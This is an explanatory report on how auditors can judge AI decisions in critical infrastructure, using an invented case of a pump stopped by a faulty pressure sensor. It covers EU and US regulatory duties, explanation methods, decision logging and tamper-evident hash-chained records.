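# Auditing AI decisions in critical infrastructure: what explanations and proofs can show

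## What an audit of an AI decision has to establish

Critical infrastructure means the systems that supply water and power, move traffic and provide other essential services. Operators have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in these systems to raise alarms, recommend actions to staff and, in a few cases, operate equipment directly. In an audit of an AI decision, an auditor uses evidence to judge whether the decision was sound, meaning right given the real state of the plant and the rules in force. The auditor is anyone outside the team that built or runs the system who has to make that judgement. The evidence may be a log, a cryptographic proof, a chart that explains a model's output or a mathematical proof about the model's behaviour. It is easy to mistake a good result from any of these for a finding that the decision itself was sound.

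In this invented case, a water utility supplies a hillside district through one pump, one main and a tank at the top of the hill. It has bought a neural network from an outside company. Once a minute, the network takes in readings from the flow and pressure sensors along the main and computes a score for the risk of a burst. When the score passes a threshold, the control system stops the pump. At 02:10 one night, the sensor at the pump outlet shows 9.2 bar, where about 6 is normal, and the flow is 60 litres a second, down from 80 by day. Engineers expect high pressure with low flow when something blocks a main downstream of the pump. The score passes the threshold and the pump stops. The night operator believes the warning, leaves the pump off and sends out a crew. By 06:00 the tank is empty and 4,000 homes have no water. The crew finds the main intact. A technician then checks the outlet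 sensor against a second gauge and finds that it reads 3 bar too high. The true pressure was 6.2 bar, and the flow had dropped because people were asleep. The regulator sends an auditor.

### Where AI sits in a control system

The network was part of an industrial control system, the devices and programs that measure a physical process and act on it. Nine national agencies describe such systems in levels in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Operational technology" means computing that touches physical equipment. The bottom level contains sensors and the actuators that move valves and motors. Above them are programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that each regulate one process. Staff monitor and direct the controllers through SCADA (supervisory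 control and data acquisition) software, and a site-wide database called the historian stores the readings. Business networks are at the top. In the pump case, a faulty sensor fed a controller, the controller ran the network and cut the motor, the night operator saw the result on a SCADA screen, and the historian stored the readings that the auditor will ask for.

The agencies list uses of AI at nearly every level. Some recent controllers run small, pre-trained models that look for anomalies, readings that depart from normal behaviour. Higher up, models detect early signs of equipment trouble, predict when a machine will need maintenance or recommend actions to staff. Language models mostly run in the offices, on data exported from the plant.

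In most of the dated examples, AI gives advice. The Suffolk County Water Authority in New York has contracted for a model that ranks its 6,100 miles of mains by how likely they are to break and how much harm a break would do, for instance to a nearby hospital. Engineers can use the ranking to choose which pipes to replace each year, according to WSHU's *Suffolk County Water Authority uses AI to prevent water main breaks* (2026). Northumbrian Water, in north-east England, ran a six-month trial from November 2025 in which software analysed recordings from acoustic sensors on pipe fittings and directed crews to suspected leaks. The company's own figure for the saving is nearly 6.4 million litres a day, as reported in Ya Libnan's *AI is helping save millions of liters of water every day* (2026). Power companies use AI to forecast demand and set maintenance priorities, according to Wilden's *Utilities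 turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026). Assistants for grid operators are at an earlier stage. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes a project in which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services will try them out on test scenarios at the laboratory's operating centre.

Direct control is less common in these accounts. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, studied software that automatically adjusts the heating and cooling of large buildings, and they describe a grid that increasingly works by the second, much faster than human operators can respond. Direct control matters to an auditor because it can remove the chance to catch a mistake. A bad ranking of pipes in Suffolk County would waste money, but an engineer could catch it before anyone dug up a street. In the pump case, no one checked the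 score before it affected the motor. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit that arrangement, and they list false alarms that cause needless downtime as a risk of any use of AI in plants, but their guidance is voluntary.

### What the network computed

A neural network does simple arithmetic in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant of its own, and passes the total to the next layer. In many networks, the total first goes through the ReLU (rectified linear unit) function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This lets a network respond to pressure, for example, only when it is above a certain level. Without such a function between layers, the whole network would amount to one weighted sum, however many layers it had.

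Cut down to two sensors and two neurons, the pump network might look like this, with p for the outlet pressure in bar and q for the flow in litres per second:

score = 0.5 × ReLU(p − 7) + 0.3 × ReLU(7 − 0.1 × q)

The control system stops the pump when the score is above 1. On the night in question, p was 9.2 and q was 60, so the pressure neuron gave 2.2, the flow neuron gave 1, and the score was 1.1 + 0.3 = 1.4. At the true pressure of 6.2 bar, the pressure neuron would have given zero, the score would have been 0.3, and the pump would have kept running.

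Anyone can read that formula, but real networks are harder to read, partly because no engineer chooses the weights. A training program adjusts them step by step until the outputs fit past examples. According to *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues, 2021), large networks often have more than 100 million weights, and the developer's intuition and experience guide the training more than any standard procedure does. The full pump network would be far smaller, with perhaps a few thousand weights for a dozen sensors, but nobody could tell from those weights at which pressures it would stop the pump. Developers find out by running the network on chosen test inputs, which leaves almost all possible inputs untried.

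### Five questions

The auditor at the water utility has five things to settle:

1. Did the approved model make this decision on these inputs?
2. Does the explanation describe what the model did?
3. Does the model keep to its specification?
4. Was the decision sound?
5. Who answers for it?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. In the pump case, the record, the explanation and the specification can all pass their checks even though the district lost its water for no good reason.

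Suppose the utility shows that the program running that night was identical to the version its engineers had approved. It also carries out a replay, running the recorded model on the recorded inputs again, and gets 1.4 a second time. This establishes which model acted and on which numbers, but not why those numbers led to a stop or whether they were true. The record shows that the network received a reading of 9.2 bar, which may not have been the actual pressure.

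The company that sold the network then produces a chart, made by a separate program after the decision, that attributes most of the score to outlet pressure. For the two-neuron version, the auditor can check this by hand, since pressure contributed 1.1 of the 1.4. The chart has fidelity, meaning that it accurately describes what the model computed. A chart that blamed low flow would have been wrong, but the replay would still have matched. Nobody can do this check by hand for large networks, so researchers have had to devise tests of fidelity. CISA and its partners call it an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for industrial plants.

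A specification is a precise statement of what a system must always or never do. Suppose the contract required the network to stop the pump whenever the measured outlet pressure is above 9 bar. The two-neuron network does this at every possible flow, because above 9 bar the pressure term exceeds 1 on its own. No explanation of the March stop could have established this, because such an explanation covers only one of the many sets of readings to which the requirement applies. A chart could also be a perfectly accurate explanation of a decision that violates the contract.

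Meeting the requirement does not make the stop right either. The engineers wrote the requirement in terms of *measured* pressure and did not specify that the network should discount a sensor whose reading conflicts with those nearby, or that the pump should keep running while the tank is low. The network could therefore meet the requirement in full and still cut off the district. To judge whether the decision was sound, the auditor needs facts from outside the model, in this case from a second gauge and a crew that inspected the pipe. Sometimes the facts lie outside the operator's plant. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid and found that its overall performance began to decline as more of the companies operating it acquired AI, because those without it struggled to respond to the others' unexpected moves. An auditor who examined only one company's decisions could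 miss this effect.

An unapproved network can also make a sound decision. If something really had blocked the main, stopping the pump would have been a sound decision even if an unapproved version of the network had made it, but the auditor would still have had to report a serious breach.

The stop was unsound in the sense used here, because soundness depends on the real state of the plant. An engineer at the utility may object that nobody could have known about the sensor at 02:10, so the stop was reasonable on the information available. That may well be true, and it matters when assigning blame. Separating soundness from blame protects the staff as well as the public, because the auditor can report that the stop was wrong, and that the control system had no check on a failing sensor, without accusing the night operator of anything.

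The remaining question is who is responsible. Candidates include the provider, which trained and sold the network; the utility, which as operator let the score control the pump with no person in between; and whoever was supposed to calibrate the sensor. CISA and its partners hold that humans are ultimately responsible for safety, and they advise operators to define each party's role in advance to avoid confusion after an incident. Responsibility has to be settled under contracts and law, and replays and proofs can only supply evidence.

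### Before use and after a failure

An auditor can take up some of these questions before the system runs. One is whether the network meets its specification, since the answer does not depend on any particular night. Berghoff and colleagues want audits to cover the whole life of a system, from planning and data through training and evaluation to operation. In the pump case, an auditor who looked at the data early could have noticed that the training examples included no faulty sensors. CISA and its partners recommend testing first on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in the live plant.

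An audit before use mostly produces rates, which cannot establish whether a particular decision was correct. Suppose tests of the pump network found one false stop in every 100,000 readings. At one reading a minute, that is about five false stops a year. If the main truly comes close to bursting once in two years, the utility should expect about ten false stops for each justified one. The agencies ask operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real events in this way. The comparison would have helped the utility decide whether to connect the network to the pump at all. It gives the auditor reason to suspect that the stop in March was false, but does not establish that it was.

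For that, the auditor has to investigate the individual decision, which depends on what was recorded at the time. The agencies recommend logging the inputs, outputs and time of every AI decision. Practice seems to lag well behind. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what an AI system had taken in, what it had done and why. This is one person's estimate, but if it is roughly right, many investigations could not establish which model acted on which inputs.

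### Who the auditors are

Internal auditors work for the operator, outside the team that runs the system. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does not require their involvement. Damen, Wiersma and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits* that companies and others increasingly regard it as essential, though all four work for Protiviti, a consultancy that sells internal audit services. They acknowledge that programming is not a core skill for internal auditors, who may therefore be unable to check an explanation method that needs delicate tuning.

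Assessment bodies, such as Germany's TÜV companies, are independent organisations that examine a product and certify it against a standard, often before it is used. They can certify only against what the standard contains. Several TÜV experts co-wrote *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff and colleagues, 2021) with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The paper found no generally accepted standards, methods or tools for auditing AI. More than four years later, CISA and its partners still described the international technical standards for AI as broadly suited to office computing and said that standards for plants were lacking.

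Sector inspectors work for the regulator of a single industry and are the most likely to arrive when a district has lost its water. In at least two US states, these regulators do not yet know all the AI systems that utilities run. New York's Public Service Commission voted on 17 September 2026 to make utilities report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). In October, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and the state's consumer advocate asked the state's utility regulator for an extensive review of AI in electricity, gas and water systems (Keller, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, 2026). Tong said his office knew the utilities were using AI but that the extent was not public. The petition seeks details of each system, its level of human oversight and the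 protocols that govern its use (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026).

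## What the law requires operators to show, and to whom

The auditor at the water utility can examine only what others hand over, and the law determines what they must hand over. In the European Union, these duties come mainly from the AI Act, which legislators amended in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the deleted and added wording. The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The provider must do most of the work, and most of the resulting evidence goes to a national authority and never reaches the public. None of these duties will bind a water or power company before 2 December 2027.

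### Which systems, and from when

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include, under point 2, AI systems meant to serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is a part intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or one whose failure endangers them. The pump network qualifies because of its intended purpose, since the provider sold it to keep the main from bursting.

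The provider defines that purpose. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, explain that the old definition risked covering more systems than the danger justified, and that a safety function now means an intended purpose "as determined by the provider". A company could therefore try to avoid the definition by marketing its product as a tool for efficient pumping. The amended Article 6 limits this. It excludes systems used solely for purposes such as optimisation, automation or convenience, where safety is not involved, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. A scheduler that shifts pumping to hours of cheap electricity could empty a hilltop tank just as the burst detector did, so its provider would struggle to argue that it is used solely for optimisation.

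The European Commission has drafted guidelines that interpret the high-risk category narrowly. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft adds the condition that a national government must have designated the operator a "critical entity" under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 EU law on keeping essential services running. The same network at an undesignated utility would not be high-risk. Operators need not tell a provider that they are designated and can instead ask for high-risk compliance in their purchasing documents, so a provider might learn that its product is high-risk only from a tender.

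The system must also directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The draft's examples of high-risk systems include AI used as a pressure sensor in water monitoring, AI that adjusts traffic lights, and anomaly detection on grid data about load, stability or shutdown. It excludes demand forecasting where other equipment handles safety, tools used only for cybersecurity, and predictive maintenance on a gas pipeline whose existing safety systems still work independently. A model like the one that ranks Suffolk County's water mains would be a borderline case in Europe, because the draft includes systems that detect maintenance needs that could directly compromise a structure if ignored. The pump network is high-risk if the utility is designated, because it detects conditions that could burst a main and automatically stops the pump. Providers of listed systems can normally argue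 that their system poses no significant risk because, for instance, it performs a narrow procedural task. McCann FitzGerald expects this argument to be of little use to providers whose systems directly protect infrastructure.

The Act required the Commission to issue these guidelines by 2 February 2026. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 June, and legislators adopted the Omnibus on 8 July, so the draft's boundaries could shift, especially for systems that have no protective function but would cause harm if they failed. The draft is not binding, and even adopted guidelines would only explain how the Commission interprets the Act, because the courts make the final decision on what it means.

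The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Legislators postponed them because the technical standards meant to help providers comply and the national arrangements for supervision and assessment were late. Systems in use before the new date stay outside the Act unless someone significantly changes their design. However, if a system is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and operator must comply by 2 August 2030. The stop in March therefore created no duties under the high-risk rules, and a private utility that never redesigns the network may never have any. Pumps and controllers often stay in service for decades, so this gap could last a long time.

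### What the provider has to prepare

Suppose instead that the provider sells the pump network in 2028, to a designated utility, with the Act fully in force.

Under Article 9, the provider must manage risk throughout the system's life. It must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set beforehand. Sensor drift is among the most foreseeable faults, so an auditor could fairly expect to find it in the risk file. But the provider chooses the thresholds. If it allowed one false stop in 50,000 readings, a system with one in 100,000 would pass and still shut down the district's pump needlessly about five times a year.

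Article 15 comes closest to covering what went wrong in the pump case. A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system itself or its surroundings, and the provider must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. The network had no defence against one bad gauge, and an inspector could call that a breach. The provider could reply that, under the article, redundancy *may* be a way to achieve robustness, and that "as possible" sets no numerical threshold. The delayed technical standards would help settle such arguments. The accuracy requirement is more concrete, because the provider must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how the provider measured this.

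All this goes into the technical documentation that Article 11 requires before sale. The documentation must demonstrate compliance to authorities clearly and comprehensively, and the provider must keep it for ten years after the sale. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. *Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of the text, says the records should help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has substantially changed, and support monitoring by both provider and operator. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. A pump log that recorded "02:10, pump stopped" but omitted the pressure of 9.2 bar would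 serve the stated purposes badly, but the auditor would have to argue this from general wording. The article also does not specify how to prove that a log is genuine.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that records of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough where people work alongside a system, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation or oversight. In the pump case, a perfect technical log would reproduce the score of 1.4 but omit why the night operator left the pump off until morning, what the screen showed, and whether the utility had ever told staff that they could overrule the alarm. It is less certain whether Article 12 already requires such records, because it refers to "events" relevant to risk and monitoring, and a court could read "events" broadly or narrowly.

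Of the high-risk requirements, Article 13 comes closest to requiring an explanation of an individual output. The system must be transparent enough for the operator to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe known circumstances that could lead to risks and, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider whose network has no explanation feature can treat the requirement to describe those capabilities as inapplicable. The general transparency duty might still make such a feature necessary in practice if operators could not otherwise interpret a score. Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023) concluded in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* that the proposed Act neither required explanation methods nor banned opaque models. That still seems true of the adopted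 text, which relies on documentation and human oversight instead.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it, and halt it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the Act does not forbid letting a score control a motor directly. In the pump case, the night operator could have restarted the pump but believed the alarm instead. Engineers also need to consider what "safe state" means. Stopping the pump protects the main from high pressure but lets the tank drain, and the provider may have considered only the main.

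### What the operator owes

Article 26 requires the utility itself to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A slow investigation could easily take longer than that.

The utility must also ensure that the data it feeds in is "relevant and sufficiently representative", as far as it controls that data. This is an odd standard for a live sensor, because a reading can be relevant and still be wrong, as the reading of 9.2 bar was when used to assess the risk of a burst. Article 10 requires providers to use training data that is as free of errors as possible, but the rule on operating data has no equivalent requirement. An inspector would probably have a stronger case under the instructions for use, which the operator must follow, if the provider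 had included a calibration schedule in them.

If the utility has reason to think that even correct use of the system may create a risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. After a serious incident, the utility must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. The provider then reports under Article 73, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within ten days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been disrupted. The provider must also investigate without delay, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes before telling the authorities. This rule would matter to an auditor who wanted to rerun the March stop on the unaltered network.

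However, the definition of a serious incident could exclude the pump case. A disruption of critical infrastructure has to be "serious and irreversible". Cutting off water to four thousand homes is serious, but the utility can switch the pump on again and refill the tank, so a provider could argue that the disruption was reversible. The stop would then be reportable only if it had led, for instance, to serious harm to someone's health or property because firefighters found no pressure in the hydrants. In many of the failures that inspectors would most like to learn from, staff restored the service and nobody was badly hurt.

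Under Article 25, an operator can become a provider. If the company had sold the network only to give advice on planning repairs, and the utility's own engineers had connected it to the motor, they would have changed its intended purpose in a way that made it high-risk. The utility would then take over the provider's duties, including the risk file, the technical documentation and the conformity assessment. The original seller would have to cooperate, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The purchase contract and the wiring diagram may therefore matter more than the network's internal workings in deciding who is responsible for the stop.

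### Who may examine the evidence

Nobody outside the provider has to examine the pump network before it is sold. Article 43 prescribes "internal control" for every Annex III area except biometrics: the provider checks its own system against the requirements and signs a declaration of conformity. The amended text in Osborne Clarke keeps this rule and states that the procedure does not involve a notified body, an assessor that a government has approved for this work. A TÜV company might never examine the network unless the utility paid for a voluntary inspection.

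The practical case for self-assessment is that the provider knows the system best and there may be too few qualified outside assessors. Under the Act, the Commission may later require outside assessment in these areas, but it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. With self-assessment, the company that judges the residual risk acceptable also wants to sell the system. If it writes the explanations too, that interest may affect them.

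A market surveillance authority has much broader access. Article 74 gives it full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as it needs them for its tasks, and remotely where appropriate. It can also obtain the logs that the provider holds on request. To get source code, the authority must show that it needs the code to assess conformity, and that tests and checks based on the data and documents have failed or proved insufficient.

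Source code may be the wrong thing to guard so closely in a neural network like the pump network, whose behaviour depends on its trained weights. Article 74 does not name weights. Annex VII of the Act allows access to the trained model and its parameters as a last resort, but it governs assessment by a notified body, which infrastructure systems do not go through. An authority could argue that it cannot carry out tests without the weights, and a cooperative provider would hand them over, but a provider that refused could argue that Article 74 does not require it to.

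The regulator's auditor may have none of these powers. They belong to whichever body the Member State has named, which is not automatically the water regulator, though the Act requires Member States to help the two kinds of authority coordinate. The Commission's AI Office becomes the sole supervisor of most systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model. Article 75 excludes infrastructure from that arrangement, so a national authority would still supervise a control-room assistant from a language-model company.

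The law requires the utility to do less for people who live in the hillside district. Before using most other high-risk systems, a private company that provides a public service must assess the effects on fundamental rights, including which groups are likely to be affected, what specific harms they face and what the company will do if those harms occur. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 27* exempts infrastructure systems from this requirement. Although the assessment would have covered rights rather than engineering, it might have prompted someone at the utility to write down who would lose water if the network was wrong and what the utility would do for them.

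Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation, but it too makes an exception for infrastructure. A person can obtain from the operator "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, along with the decision's main elements. The right applies where the output of a system listed in Annex III leads to a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on that person, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, current to 27 July 2026, excludes systems under point 2 of Annex III, the critical infrastructure category, so a resident has no right under this article to an explanation of why the water supply failed.

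The exception is easy to defend for the pump case, because stopping a motor is hardly a decision about any resident, and detailed explanations of protective systems could help an attacker. It is harder to defend for a system that chooses which districts lose power during a shortage. Someone who depends on a ventilator at home may be more affected by that choice than by a rejected loan. A utility could describe its criteria in general terms without publishing its control logic, so secrecy does not seem to require withholding all explanation.

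### European rules that do ask for reasons or evidence

Data protection law requires operators to show more when a machine decides about a person. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her as a poor risk. On 27 February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because a person could not readily understand them. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result, which computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. If the company claimed trade secrets, it had to show them to the data protection authority or a court, which would then weigh the company's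 interests against hers.

This judgment also binds infrastructure operators, but only when they make fully automated decisions with personal data. A water company that let software cut off customers based on their payment records would have to explain those decisions. The pump network used pressure and flow along a main, which are not personal data, so the residents cannot rely on the judgment.

They might do better under the new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, which expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A person who has suffered harm and presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can require that evidence in an easily understandable form. If the defendant fails to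 disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

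These are stronger tools than anything a resident has under the AI Act, and they give a provider a reason to keep good records, since it might lose the case if a log is missing. But the Directive compensates individuals only for death, injury, lost data and damage to property not used exclusively for work, so it does not cover a morning without water. If the sudden loss of pressure had wrecked a household's boiler, the owner could sue the provider and ask for the records. However, the pump network went into service too early for the new rules to apply, and lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product under the old directive.

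NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity, lets authorities inspect operators of essential services on site, order regular or targeted security audits by an independent body, and demand evidence that operators carry out their security policies. The directive covers energy, transport and drinking water, though most duties depend on the operator's size. It concerns the security of networks and information systems, so an auditor would check who could change the pump network's weights but would have little reason to check whether those weights were any good. An event that compromises the integrity of data or the availability of a service can count as an incident even if there was no attacker, and operators must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The March stop might therefore be reportable under NIS2 as a cybersecurity incident even though it falls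 outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. That argument may fail because a miscalibrated gauge is an ordinary equipment fault, but a cautious utility would probably report the stop.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lists AI used in supplying energy and producing drinking water as "high-impact". Companies that offer such AI, or services built on it, must have a plan for explaining the final result, the main criteria behind it and the training data in outline, as far as is technically feasible. The Act also states the principle that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of those criteria, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. Europe's Article 86 has no comparable entitlement for infrastructure. The Korean Act's feasibility condition could remove much of the protection it offers, because the provider of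 a large neural network can say that no reliable account of its criteria exists. It is also unclear whether running a pump on a distribution main counts as *producing* drinking water. The duties are binding, but the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, so an auditor there depends on rules for each sector. Electricity has the strictest rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) administers mandatory standards for the bulk power system (large power plants and high-voltage lines), and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission enforces them. NERC's regional bodies audit the main grid operators about every three years and ask for documents that prove compliance with each requirement.

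These standards were not written for neural networks, but their rules on access control, security management and configuration changes apply to AI that interacts with operational technology, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026). Companies may find the rules hard to meet when a provider updates its model often. In an audit, the company would have to show that it had controlled and documented a change to the software. This would help an auditor establish which version was running, but not why the model shut down a generator or whether it should have.

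According to Mondaq, it is unsettled whether a reliability violation caused by an AI decision brings the same enforcement as one caused by a person. It is also unclear who would be liable for the resulting damage. An injured party might sue the AI vendor over a defective product or the power company for supervising the AI carelessly. If the AI controlled a safety-critical system, the injured party might also argue for strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. The power company's insurance may exclude all of this liability.

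The pump case would fall outside NERC's standards because it concerns water. If the utility were privately owned, the case would probably go to a state utility commission. As of August 2026, no such commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, and only Arizona had a formal inquiry open. It had asked electric, gas and water utilities how they used AI in forecasting, procurement and planning. New York's binding order of September goes further by requiring operators to list and describe their systems, but it does not require them to justify a decision.

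Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires anyone who lets an AI system control critical infrastructure, in whole or in part, to adopt a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's framework is voluntary everywhere else, but in Montana it helps determine whether an operator has met this duty. An auditor there could ask whether the utility had a policy and whether it was reasonable, but the statute does not require the utility to explain a particular stop.

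NIST is now adapting that framework to infrastructure. In *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, a concept note dated 7 April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announce a voluntary "profile" that will guide operators towards specific practices and help them tell suppliers what they need. They list explainability, deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the sector's stringent requirements. Deterministic behaviour means that the same inputs always produce the same output; without it, a replay may not match the original decision. Their examples include diagnostic assistants with traceable, auditable rationales and systems that predict grid stability with verifiable performance guarantees. The note is only a two-page plan that asks for comments, and it does not define how good an explanation has to be or how anyone should test it.

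The joint guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is also voluntary, although its advice on logging is more detailed than what Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires for a pump. After an accident, a claimant's lawyer could cite the guidance as evidence of what a careful operator would have done. Voluntary advice often gains some legal weight this way.

### Reasons for a decision and descriptions of a computation

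Courts and regulators ask for explanations so that somebody can contest a decision or answer for it. Explanation methods describe how a model's output depends on its inputs. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that even a good description of this kind often leaves the legal question open, because knowing the rule a model follows does not establish that the rule is justified. They propose also requiring the people who built the model to document what they chose and why.

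In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) examined what several areas of European law would need from an explanation, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors. Each area needed different properties, and current methods did not fully satisfy any of them. The main weaknesses were poor fidelity and the lack of a measure of how far to trust the explanation. A single explanation is therefore unlikely to serve a household's complaint, a damages claim and a safety inspection equally well, even though a utility would prefer to produce only one.

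The mismatch is only partial. For the two-neuron pump network, the kind of counterfactual that the Court of Justice had in mind is easy to work out. With the flow at 60 litres a second, the pump would have kept running at any reading up to 8.4 bar. The auditor then knows to check the pressure, and a second gauge showing 6.2 bar is evidence that it was low enough for the pump to keep running. The same counterfactual would give a resident grounds for complaint if the resident had a right to receive it.

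It gives no reason for stopping the pump at 8.4 bar, or for letting the network act on a single gauge. The auditor would have to look for a justification in the provider's test results, training data and file of foreseeable risks. The market surveillance authority can demand these under the AI Act, but a water regulator may not have that power.

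## Records, replay and cryptographic proof of which model decided

To judge whether the stop in March was right, the auditor first needs to know which network produced it and from which readings. The utility's equipment must have recorded this information at 02:10, because nobody can reconstruct most of it later. With good records, the auditor can rerun the network and compare the scores. If the provider won't share the weights, it can instead supply a cryptographic proof of the score, which should take about a second to generate for a network this small.

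### What to record at the moment of decision

To check the pump network later, an auditor would need more than the inputs, outputs and time that CISA and its partners advise operators to log.

| Record | In the pump case | Use in a later check |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 13.2 milliamps from the outlet pressure sensor, and the flow meter's signal | Tells a sensor fault from a conversion fault |
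| Processed inputs | 9.2 bar, 60 litres a second | These are the numbers the network received |
| Model version | A fingerprint of the weights file | Identifies the exact network |
| Software version | The program that ran the network, and its mathematical libraries | Lets the auditor rebuild the same calculation |
| Settings and threshold | Stop the pump above 1 | Links the score to the action |
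| Output | Score 1.4, stop command sent | Gives the replay something to match |
| Operator's action | Accepted the warning, left the pump off, sent a crew | Separates the network's part from the staff's |
| Clock | 02:10, and the source of the time | Puts records from different machines in order |

The sensor's raw signal is easy to leave out of the record. Many industrial sensors send a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If the outlet sensor covers 0 to 16 bar, each milliamp above 4 adds one bar, so 13.2 milliamps means 9.2 bar. A bad gauge can produce a false pressure, but so can a technician who enters the wrong range in the controller, and the auditor needs both the current and the pressure to tell which happened. Clock errors are harder to notice. If the clocks on the controller and the SCADA screen are three minutes apart, an auditor may match the 02:10 stop with the readings from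 02:07.

American guidance on such records is still limited. NIST reviewed the monitoring of deployed AI in March 2026 and found fragmented logs and no widely accepted standards for monitoring tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*. After a workshop in May, NIST announced plans to revise its incident response guide, SP 800-61, and perhaps its log management guide, SP 800-92. The logging work would cover model life cycle events, telemetry, provenance and forensic evidence. The incident guide may gain a separate part on misuse and malfunction, which would cover a needless pump stop that no attack caused. MeriTalk reports that the plans have no deadlines.

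On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency issued narrower guidance, consisting of ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators among the agencies' examples. The March stop would not qualify, because the control system cut the motor as its engineers had arranged, but the advice on evidence would still have suited the utility. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations should preserve the model's weights and environment as far as an investigation needs them, and check that logging works before restarting an agent.

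### Hashes and append-only logs

The utility keeps the log and can therefore edit it, but hash functions make such edits visible. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing one digit gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a string. A hash can therefore identify a model. If the engineers recorded the hash of the weights file when they approved the network, the auditor can compare it with the hash of the file on the controller.

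An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. To let others check this, each entry includes the hash of the previous one. If somebody at the utility later changed the operator's record from "warning accepted" to "no warning shown", that entry's hash would no longer match the copy in the next entry.

On its own, a hash chain stops only a careless forger, because whoever holds the log can recompute all the later hashes in seconds. The utility therefore has to deposit the latest hash with someone else, such as the regulator, perhaps once an hour. If anyone then rewrote the entries it covers, the log's hash would no longer match the deposited one. The deposit doesn't expose entries falsified before it was made, or events that the equipment never logged.

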